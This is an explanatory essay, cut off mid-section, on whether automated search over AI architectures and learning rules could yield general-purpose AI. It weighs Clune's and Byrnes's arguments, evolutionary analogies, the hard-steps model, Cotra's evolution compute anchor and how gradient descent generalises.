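# Could an automated search over system designs find general-purpose AI?

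## What it means to search for a design

People decide what today's artificial intelligence systems consist of and how they will learn, and computers then carry out the learning, usually on a great deal of data. One proposed route to general-purpose AI (a single system that can learn and do most of the cognitive work people do, including tasks its makers did not foresee) is to have a computer design the system too. A program would generate whole system designs, train and score each one, keep the best designs, and derive new ones from them. Much of the proposal's appeal comes from its rough similarity to natural selection, which produced brains.

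### One small search

Suppose someone wants a program that reads handwritten digits. The usual tool is a neural network, a chain of arithmetic arranged in layers, which turns the pixels of an image into ten numbers, one per digit. The largest of the ten is its answer. A few terms describe how such a network comes to work:

- The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the arithmetic, thousands of them in a small network and billions in a large one.
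- The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training images.
- The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
- The *architecture* is the layout of the network: how many layers it has, of what kind, and how they connect.
- A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone picks before training and that training leaves alone, such as the number of layers.

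Training uses gradient descent, which repeats one step many times. Each step computes the gradient of the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size.

Training does not determine how many layers the network should have, so a short program tries two, four and eight. For each depth, the program trains a network to the end, tests it on a thousand images that played no part in the training, and records the percentage the network gets right. If the results are 94, 97 and 96 percent, the program keeps four layers. The training of each network is the *inner loop*, and the program that picks depths and compares results is the *outer loop*. Each depth is a *candidate*, the three depths together are the *search space*, and the percentage is the *score*. The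 outer loop looks for the design d with the highest score S(w_d), where w_d are the weights that training produces under design d.

This small example already has the features that cause trouble at larger scale. The outer loop could only return two, four or eight layers, because its search space held no other options. It also got very little information for the computing it used, since each complete training run gave it one number, while gradient descent gets a slope for every weight at every step. The winner led by ten images in a thousand, and a second run from different starting weights might well reverse that lead.

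Turing (1950) described much the same arrangement with a person in the outer loop. He estimated that sixty programmers, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day, might take fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in typed conversation, provided they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, since the first would probably not be a good one. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for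 a random one.

### Weights, designs and learning rules

Discussions of the idea often slide between three activities that all go by the name of search.

Ordinary training is a search through the possible weights of one fixed network. Every large neural network comes from such a search, so the success of these networks is not by itself evidence that a search over designs would work.

A search over designs changes the parts of a system that are fixed before learning starts: the architecture, the training code, and the surrounding software. The experiment with three depths is a very small example of such a search.

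A search for a learning rule changes the procedure the system uses to learn. In the digit example, the outer loop would try other formulas in place of w ← w − η∇L(w) and keep the one that made networks learn best. Strictly speaking, the learning rule is part of the design, but it deserves separate treatment because a better rule could improve learning on every later task and because people disagree most sharply about whether machines will find one.

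This last ambition is almost forty years old. In his Munich diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber (1987) took a method that evolves computer programs and applied it to itself, so that evolution would improve the method of evolving, with further levels on top. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) estimates that computing then cost about a hundred million times what it does today. He also complains that people now use "meta-learning", the usual name for learning to learn, too loosely. He doesn't count training on one set of images to learn another set faster, or tuning hyperparameters. He reserves the term for a system that can rewrite its own learning algorithm in any way a computer can express. Most automated searches over designs don't meet that standard.

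The boundaries blur when a search over weights produces a learning rule that nobody wrote down. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) describes networks that feed their own earlier activity back into themselves. An outer process trains their weights over many tasks and then freezes them. The networks still improve at a new task because they learn through changes in their activity. In the experiments Clune cites, which used simple tasks, such networks learned when to explore and when to exploit what they had already found.

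### Clune's proposal

Clune's paper makes the fullest case for automating everything. He thinks most of the field is on a "manual path" with two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, one or two per paper, such as a kind of memory, a way of exploring or a better optimiser. Someone must later put the blocks together. Clune listed dozens of candidate blocks and called the list very partial, but combining them seems to worry him more. Blocks interact, so a memory module that works well with some partners may fail with others, and a machine with hundreds of opaque parts would be very hard to debug. The successful combinations he knew of joined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Combining them all might take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but the profession rewards small teams that publish often.

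Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn both the blocks and their arrangement. It has three "pillars": the search for architectures, the search for learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of learning environments, meaning the tasks, worlds and training data in which candidates learn. Clune includes the third because a system that learns to learn has to practise on a range of tasks, and if people had to write all of them, they would only be replacing one kind of manual work with another. His group's early attempt at generating environments, an algorithm named POET, produced obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. It altered existing courses, kept a new one if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots, and moved the best robot to it for training. Clune considers this pillar the hardest and least studied, partly because he expects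 any direct score for general intelligence to mislead the search.

Clune's main argument is historical. Computer vision began with hand-written programs. Researchers then designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features too, and performed better. Clune found the same sequence in speech and translation, and saw it beginning in architecture search, which had the best results on two standard image-recognition benchmarks when he wrote. He expects learned parts to keep replacing hand-made ones until the learning algorithms themselves are learned.

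He draws here on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Sutton claims that methods that use ever cheaper computing have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, deep networks prevailed. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that let the machine make discoveries itself.

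This history is good evidence, but arguably for a weaker claim than Clune needs. In all of Sutton's cases, people designed the program that did the searching or the learning. The chess machine searched over moves, and the vision networks came from a search over weights. Sutton notes that those networks still use convolution, a hand-designed architecture in which a layer applies the same small filter all over an image. So the evidence is very strong for learned weights. In 2019 there was some evidence for learned architectures and little for learned learning rules, where the successes Clune could report were mostly on small networks and simple problems. Extending the trend to the whole design is a reasonable bet, but it is an extrapolation.

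Clune presents his thesis as a bet. He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he professed "high uncertainty" and said either could win. He expected hand-built systems to perform better in the near and middle term, and he said the outcome depended on computing power that did not yet exist. The search would also start with some parts supplied by people, perhaps the types of artificial neuron or the rule that keeps the population of candidates varied. One of his hedges makes the thesis harder to test. If a handful of simple blocks turned out to be enough, he would count that as support for his side, but a supporter of the manual path could equally claim it.

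*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that adopts Clune's three pillars, reports that most work on meta-learning has gone into learning algorithms, followed by architectures, with very little on environments. *GREMLIN* (2026) combines two of the pillars, environments and learning algorithms. It built random games out of neural networks and used them as practice material in a search that found an improved learning rule. DQN, a human-designed reinforcement-learning method from the 2010s, still did better on most of the games, and the paper acknowledges that the new rule might level off below DQN's performance.

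Clune's own approach has also changed. The 2019 paper favoured learning in simulated worlds, with human data as a possible way to speed it up. In the abstract of a later talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he described unsupervised pre-training as probably essential. In this method, a network first learns from a large amount of unlabelled data, such as video. The change seems substantial, because a search that starts from recorded human behaviour doesn't have to rediscover everything from simple beginnings.

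Clune now has funding for a related idea, AI that improves itself. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he explains that he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on it, though he regards the dangers of superintelligence as tremendous. The team plans to begin by building AI that improves AI, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes Clune's odds for a self-improving AI as around ten percent within two years and fifty percent within five. As a founder, Clune has an obvious stake in this forecast, and a self-improving AI need not amount to general-purpose AI. Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just finished a Stanford doctorate on the subject and was more cautious. Yang pointed out that people still choose which part of the code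 to improve and still have to check whether the result is any good.

### Byrnes's three conditions

Whether a search "finds" general-purpose AI depends a good deal on what the search has to contribute. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, is useful here because he wrote down exactly what he was denying. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for general-purpose AI.) He defines the analogy with evolution by three conditions, all of which must hold:

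- *Outer and inner.* People write and run an outer algorithm, an automated search that finds an inner algorithm.
- *Outer as lead designer.* The outer algorithm does the bulk of the real design work. The inner algorithm might contain, say, a planning procedure that its programmers have no idea is there.
- *Inner as AGI.* The inner algorithm is the general AI by itself and can work without the outer one. A person faced with a hard question, Byrnes points out, does not ask for a few generations of descendants to work on it.

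Byrnes uses "outer" and "inner" differently from the two loops above. His outer algorithm can be gradient descent, with the trained network as the inner algorithm, so his conditions also cover the training of a single language model. In the digit example, training a single model would be one pass of the inner loop.

Byrnes thinks general AI is unlikely to arrive with all three conditions in place, but he is comfortable with scenarios that meet two of them. If the automated search is not the lead designer, it adjusts depths, step sizes and layouts inside a learning algorithm that people wrote and understand. He finds it "totally plausible" that such tuning will play a part. If the inner algorithm does not stand alone, the system keeps learning while it works, as a person does during a conversation. Byrnes thinks this is likely. If there is no split between outer and inner algorithms, the process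 is programming rather than search.

He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution.

Clune's programme, carried through in full, comes close to meeting all three conditions, so it is very nearly what Byrnes doubts. Both draw on much the same history. Clune sees learning replacing hand design one part at a time, while Byrnes emphasizes that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, including those that replaced hand-made features. Byrnes also gives a reason why the trend might stop short of replacing human-designed learning algorithms. He argues that automated design suits algorithms that need little computation and are hopelessly complicated, like the one that tells a truck from a car, whereas learning algorithms need a lot of computation and rest on a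 few general principles, so they suit human designers. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the principles being few and within human reach. Each competitive learning rule found by a search would weaken it, though the one in *GREMLIN* does so only slightly because it still mostly performs worse than DQN.

A yes to the modest version, with people as lead designers, therefore says little about Clune's version. Either one, however, needs the following:

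- A reason to think it possible at all. Natural selection is the one known precedent, and its price matters as much as its success.
- A way to train each candidate so that it works on data it has not met. Gradient descent usually manages this, for reasons that are not obvious.
- Some structure in the problem for the search to exploit, since there are theorems about how any search fares without it.
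- A score, and tasks on which to compute it.
- A space of designs that contains something good enough, whether the outer loop varies architectures, learning rules or both.
- A source of proposals. Turing had the experimenter's insight in mind and evolution had mutation; a language model that writes code is a newer option.
- A budget, because every score costs a training run or some cheaper stand-in for one.
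- A way to judge the winner on tests that had no part in choosing it. In the digit example the thousand images picked the four-layer network, so its 97 percent is probably a little flattering.

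## What evolution shows and what it cost

Natural selection has no foresight and no knowledge of brains, yet it produced human intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned this fact into an argument with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He conceded that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

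Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find two different arguments here. One takes evolution as evidence about the difficulty of the problem: if a blind process solved it, clever engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method suits them. The other is closer to an automated search over designs, and it runs as follows:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
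- If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that most planets with life would get there.
- Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the same amount of selection on a human timescale.
- So evolutionary programs on those computers will produce systems with human-level intelligence.

Supporters of the first argument often cite birds, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The comparison is fair, but Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds and then worked as engineers, with no automated search over flying machines. Evolution could likewise prove that general intelligence is possible even if building it requires no outer-loop search. The second argument does give that search a role,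 but it also assumes that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky and that we can obtain enough computing power to repeat its work.

### Lucky planets

Evolution's success in producing human-level intelligence does not, alone, obviously show whether that outcome was likely. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilisation that looks into its own past finds that evolution succeeded, just as a survey of lottery winners would find that everyone in it had won, whatever the odds.

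How badly this damages the argument depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. One of these people learns that she is in room 7. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, she treats herself as a random draw from everyone who exists. A room number of ten or below was certain on heads and had a one percent chance on tails, so she puts the probability of heads at 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, she also gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier before she learns her room number, which cancels the effect of learning it, so she puts the probability of heads at 1/2.

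The Self-Indication Assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where intelligence is common has vastly more observers like us. In the example above, it multiplies the odds by 10^1000, which would outweigh any biological evidence. That seems far too strong. The same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, given any positive prior probability that it does. If the Self-Sampling Assumption is applied to evolved intelligent beings, the mere fact that humans evolved is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The evidence then has to come from details that the selection effect did not guarantee.

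Some of the abilities behind human intelligence evolved more than once. Humans could exist only if each necessary innovation arose once among their ancestors, but it did not have to arise again elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. So evolving a clever animal from a creature with a worm's nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck.

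Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus brains may work in a way that does not extend to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. They also note that all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the neuron itself could have been a fluke. Their last caveat is that no second species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the first species to get there may well prevent the next.

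### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution is another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime, although there is no obvious connection between how long intelligence takes to evolve and how long stars last. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we would expect humans to have appeared when the Earth was younger. If it usually takes far longer, it will evolve on only the few planets where it happens to arise before the star burns out, and often late in that period. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

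His model assumes that the path to intelligence contains n *hard steps* in a fixed order, each so unlikely that its average waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. Suppose step i has a small, constant chance λ_i of happening in any year. The probability that the steps happen at particular times t_1 < t_2 < … < t_n is then roughly proportional to λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_n, whatever those times are. Among planets that complete every step while habitable, all ordered sets of times are therefore about equally likely, so the steps are evenly spaced on average. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of the m-th step as m × t_h/(n + 1), where t_h is the habitable lifetime.

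That formula does not contain the λs, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that would take a million years to pick on average opens about as quickly as one that would take ten hours. The timing of evolution can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but it cannot show how hard they were, and the rarity of intelligence depends on both.

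Researchers disagree even on the number of hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compare eight published lists, which name between two and ten steps. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of humans. Researchers call a step hard mainly because it seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why it seems that way. The step may have happened more than once, with the other lineages dying out without a trace. For instance, biologists long thought that the light-harvesting organelles of plants and algae had a single origin, more than a billion years ago, when a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium. Then they realised that an amoeba had done much the same only about 100 million years ago. Its lineage has three known photosynthetic species,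 and if they had lived and died out in the deep past, we probably wouldn't know about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to make an innovation may have left no room for others to do the same.

Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become habitable for complex life, partly because oxygen built up slowly. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

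Watson defends the model but accepts that changes on Earth caused delays. He puts the emergence of humans at 0.8 of the habitable lifetime, which gives n = 4 in the simple formula. He then allows for 1.5 billion years in which no further step could happen because the Earth was still changing after the previous one. The expected time of the last step becomes (n × t_h + Δ)/(n + 1), where t_h is the habitable lifetime and Δ is the total delay. With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, n falls to about 2.7. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cells from which animals and plants descend, and humans. Telescopes may eventually help to test whether hard steps exist. If there are none, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on long-lived planets with life, but Watson expects them to be very rare.

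Most of this hardly matters for a search over AI designs, because engineers have electricity and do not need to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Luck matters more in the period after nervous systems appeared, and the evidence there is fairly encouraging. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence against a great barrier early in that period, and Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Even one could defeat the argument. Watson thinks the emergence of humans was such a step, since a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years and only one did. Mills and colleagues reply that other species have nearly all the components of human intelligence, and that humans may have driven their closest rivals to extinction.

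### The evolution anchor

Suppose luck was not the problem. The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra picked several guesses about the computation it might need, each based on a biological comparison, and turned them into a weighted average, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. The most demanding guess, the *evolution anchor*, is the total computation that nervous systems performed from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Cotra multiplies three quantities:

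- *Time.* The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds.
- *Population.* Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, number between 10^20 and 10^22 today. Cotra takes 10^21 as the typical number of animals alive at any moment.
- *Work per animal.* A nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10,000 FLOP per second.

Multiplying the population by the computation per animal gives 10^25 FLOP per second, and multiplying that by the time gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. The calculation uses worms throughout, but including large brains would not change it much. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and for most of the period there were no people.

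Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation using insects. They assumed that all 10^19 insects have the brain of a fruit fly, with 100,000 neurons, and added a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes between about one and ten billion FLOP per second, depending on how much of its chemistry matters. Over a billion years, these figures give a total of between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (Their own range, stated as the speed of a computer that would finish in a year, has the same upper end but a lower end about a thousand times smaller.) Cotra's figure is therefore near the low end, where neurons are modeled as very simple devices.

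As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train a single AI system was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is about 200 trillion times as large. The computation used in a training run would have to double 47 or 48 times to reach that amount.

### Why the bill could be smaller or larger

Cotra treats the anchor as something like an upper bound, and there are good reasons to expect engineers to need less. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and often worked against it, because a bigger brain uses energy and takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those that help immune systems fight parasites and help parasites evade them. Mutations that had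 already proved harmful many times kept occurring. An engineer could reward problem-solving directly, arrange the tests in order of difficulty, and notice when the search is stuck.

Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements could plausibly cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't say whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. Bringing Cotra's figure down to the size of one Grok 4 run takes a little over 14, near the middle of that range. So the search might need a trivial amount of compute or a hopelessly large one, and the anchor does little to show which.

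Repeating evolution could also take more computation than Cotra estimated. The estimate counts only what happens inside nervous systems, but a program would have to simulate the environment too, including the ground, the weather, prey and other animals. Sempere (2022) argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that this omission could make the estimate too low by many orders of magnitude. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom note that robots would have to operate in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

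The omission is more serious the more realistic the simulated world has to be. Simulating a world down to its molecules is infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this much detail is needed, and they expect an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, since AI systems already learn a good deal from games and text. But nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simple world, so the idea that a simpler world would reduce the computation needed is also a conjecture.

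Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computation evolution could have used. Erasing one bit of information at the Earth's temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the Earth radiates heat at only about 10^17 watts, so the whole planet could have performed somewhat fewer than 10^54 erasures in 600 million years. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* starts from a limit of this kind and examines whether selection effects undermine it as an upper bound on the computation needed to produce intelligence. They might, because if intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a million, a search that copied evolution would need about a million Earths' worth of computation for a reasonable chance of success, and no measurement made on this Earth would reveal the extra factor.

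An upper bound based on evolution also assumes that engineers could set up a search as good as evolution's. Natural selection worked on genomes that could encode a human brain and could reach that design through a long series of small, viable changes. Nobody knows how to define a search space for AI designs with both properties, and without one, even 10^41 FLOP would not guarantee success.

### A learner in 750 megabytes

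The computation needed also depends on how much the outer loop has to find. The size of the human genome supports Byrnes's comparison of it to engineers' code. Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. A brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Even if every letter of the genome described the brain, there would be only about 0.06 bits for each neuron. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram, let alone the vocabulary of a language. It must mainly specify how to grow a brain that then learns from experience.

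"Mainly" matters because compact instructions can generate a lot of structure, and evolution clearly supplied some ready-made behaviour. Many animals walk within hours of birth, and Byrnes himself mentions people's instinctive reaction to big hairy spiders. Even a short design can be very hard to find, since six billion bits allow 2^6,000,000,000 different genomes. The size of the genome limits how much the outer loop must specify, but it doesn't follow that the search takes little compute.

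Still, if evolution mostly supplied a learner, an outer loop can leave the inner loop to learn most knowledge. Byrnes describes a chicken-and-egg problem for early humans, who gained nothing from sharing ideas until others listened, or from listening until others shared. AI developers have a large advantage here because they can give each candidate a recorded culture from the start. But a candidate must learn some of that culture before anyone can tell whether it is a good learner, so scoring each candidate takes a lot of computation.

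### Evolution's two loops

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that evolution is a bad guide to AI training altogether. He argues against the expectation that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability because humans did. His argument starts from the difference in speed between learning and evolution. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. When the animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost. Human culture reduced this loss by letting people pass on part of what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

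On this account, humans advanced rapidly because culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost. AI developers put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the resulting weights, so they don't waste a comparable amount of learning. Pope doubts that it would ever be efficient to give an inner loop even several orders of magnitude more resources than the outer one.

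Pope's criticism doesn't undermine the existence argument, since natural selection produced intelligence, however wastefully. But it is a reason not to copy evolution's method. An outer loop that trained every candidate from scratch, took one number from it and then deleted it would repeat the waste Pope describes. A better search would let candidates inherit weights or data from their predecessors, which would make 10^41 FLOP a poor estimate of the compute it needs.

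Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long *chain of thought* (a sequence of intermediate steps) before they answer, complicate the contrast. In a later online discussion of Pope's argument, one reader suggested that very long chains of thought on hard problems come close to the arrangement Pope had considered absurd, in which a powerful inner process runs for a long time without supervision and the outer process corrects it only occasionally. Another participant replied that training can adjust the weights in response to the contents of the chain, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes, and that the model keeps what it has already learned when it starts a new problem. Both differences are real, but if training rewards only the final answer, a great deal of reasoning can yield just one small piece of feedback, which is closer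 to evolution's two loops than the training Pope had in mind.

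## How gradient descent finds functions that work on new data

An outer loop can leave most of the learning to the inner loop only if the inner loop learns well. In nearly all current systems the inner loop is gradient descent, which finds workable settings for millions or billions of weights with a practical amount of computation. Those settings also tend to work on data the network wasn't trained on. Gradient descent's efficiency has a simple geometric explanation, but researchers still disagree about why the settings it finds work on new data.

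### A slope for every weight

The update rule, w ← w − η∇L(w) with step size η, needs a slope for every weight. Most training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

The slopes come from a procedure called *backpropagation*. Take a tiny network with two weights in a chain. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get a prediction p. The loss is ½(p − y)², where y is the right answer. If x = 2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and y = 2, then h = 6, p = 3 and the loss is 0.5. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards:

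- The slope of the loss with respect to p is p − y = 1.
- The slope for w₂ is that number times h, which is 6.
- The slope with respect to h is 1 × w₂ = 0.5.
- The slope for w₁ is 0.5 × x = 1.

Each line of the calculation reuses a number that the program already has. In a large network, one backward pass therefore gives the slope for every weight and takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. Measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight.

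A search without slopes could step in a random direction and check whether the loss fell, but in a large network it would make far less progress per step. In a space of d weights, a direction can be written as a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along the first one, the first of those squares is the squared cosine of the angle between the random direction and the gradient. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so all d squares have the same average, which must be 1/d. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the largest reduction available along a line is proportional to this squared cosine. So in a network with a million weights, a random step makes on average a millionth of the progress of a step along the gradient, even if the search can reverse the step and choose its best length.

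More careful analyses give the same scaling. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) studies methods that use only values of the loss, and its upper bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to d for many ways of choosing the random directions.

The penalty is smaller for a search with some information about where to look. For instance, a weight whose input is always zero cannot affect the output, so a search can skip it. *An Educated Guess* (2026) uses statistics of each layer's inputs to choose better directions and reports much better alignment with the true gradient on two sets of small images. Small networks can be trained with even less information. In *RSO*, Tripathi and Singh (2020) changed one weight at a time and kept the change if the loss on a small batch fell. They reached 99.1 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 81.8 percent on CIFAR-10,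 a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Random search can even compete on a large language model, provided that the model has already been trained. *Iterative RandOpt* adds random noise to a trained model's weights many times, keeps the versions that do best on a task, combines their answers by majority vote, trains a single model to imitate the combination, and repeats. Its developers report 92.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with a model of seven billion weights. They say this beats standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of computing. If the result holds up, gradient descent must have brought the model to a point where many better models are close by, so that a random change to the weights has a fair chance of finding one.

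### Fitting is not learning

A low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a random one, then trained ordinary networks on the result without changing any settings. A picture of a frog was now as likely to be labeled "truck" as anything else, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes, a network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on random labels.

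These are the CIFAR-10 results without any *regularisation*, which is the general name for measures that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights:

| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
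| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10 percent of the time. The same network, trained in the same way, can learn real patterns or memorise nonsense, and reach the same training accuracy either way.

This was a problem for the standard theory of the time, which derived its guarantees from limits on what a class of models could fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels, and the better they can, the weaker the guarantee. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the puzzle, explains that the networks cannot form a simple class even in some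 hidden sense, because a simple class would have done badly on the random labels during training, and the networks did not.

Regularisation doesn't explain most of Inception's success on new images either. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the images raised its test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 percent.

The three networks in the table are of similar size and all fit the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from 52 to 86 percent. Gradient descent trained all of them, so most of that gap must come from the design. An outer loop that ranked these designs by how well they fit the training data would rank them equally.

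### A problem with infinitely many answers

The explanation also needs *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learner to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. The smallest case has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The model predicts w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

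Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with the loss ½(prediction − 5)². The gradient is the error times the input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and each step halves the error. The weights approach (1, 2), where their path meets the line of exact solutions. The path is perpendicular to that line, so (1, 2) is the exact solution closest to zero. Its length is √5, or about 2.24, while another exact solution, (5, 0), has length 5.

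The choice of weights affects predictions on new inputs. For (2, 0), the weights (1, 2) predict 2 and the weights (5, 0) predict 10. Both fit the training example, so the learning rule and the starting point determine which weights gradient descent finds. If it had started at (3, 0), it would have ended at (3.4, 0.8).

Zhang and colleagues show that when a linear model has more weights than examples, SGD starting from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data, because every step adds a multiple of some training input. This solution can work well on new data. Using a fixed measure of similarity between images and no regularisation, they fitted MNIST exactly this way and got a test error of 1.2 percent. But a shorter solution does not always predict better. When they passed the images through a standard filter before fitting, the error fell to 0.6 percent while the length of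 the solution rose from about 220 to 390. They call the shortest-solution idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

### The optimiser or the map

For deep networks, many researchers have looked for something similar in the optimiser (the training algorithm). The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that generalise. For particular losses and networks, researchers have proved that gradient descent ends at weights with a small norm, or at boundaries with a wide margin between classes.

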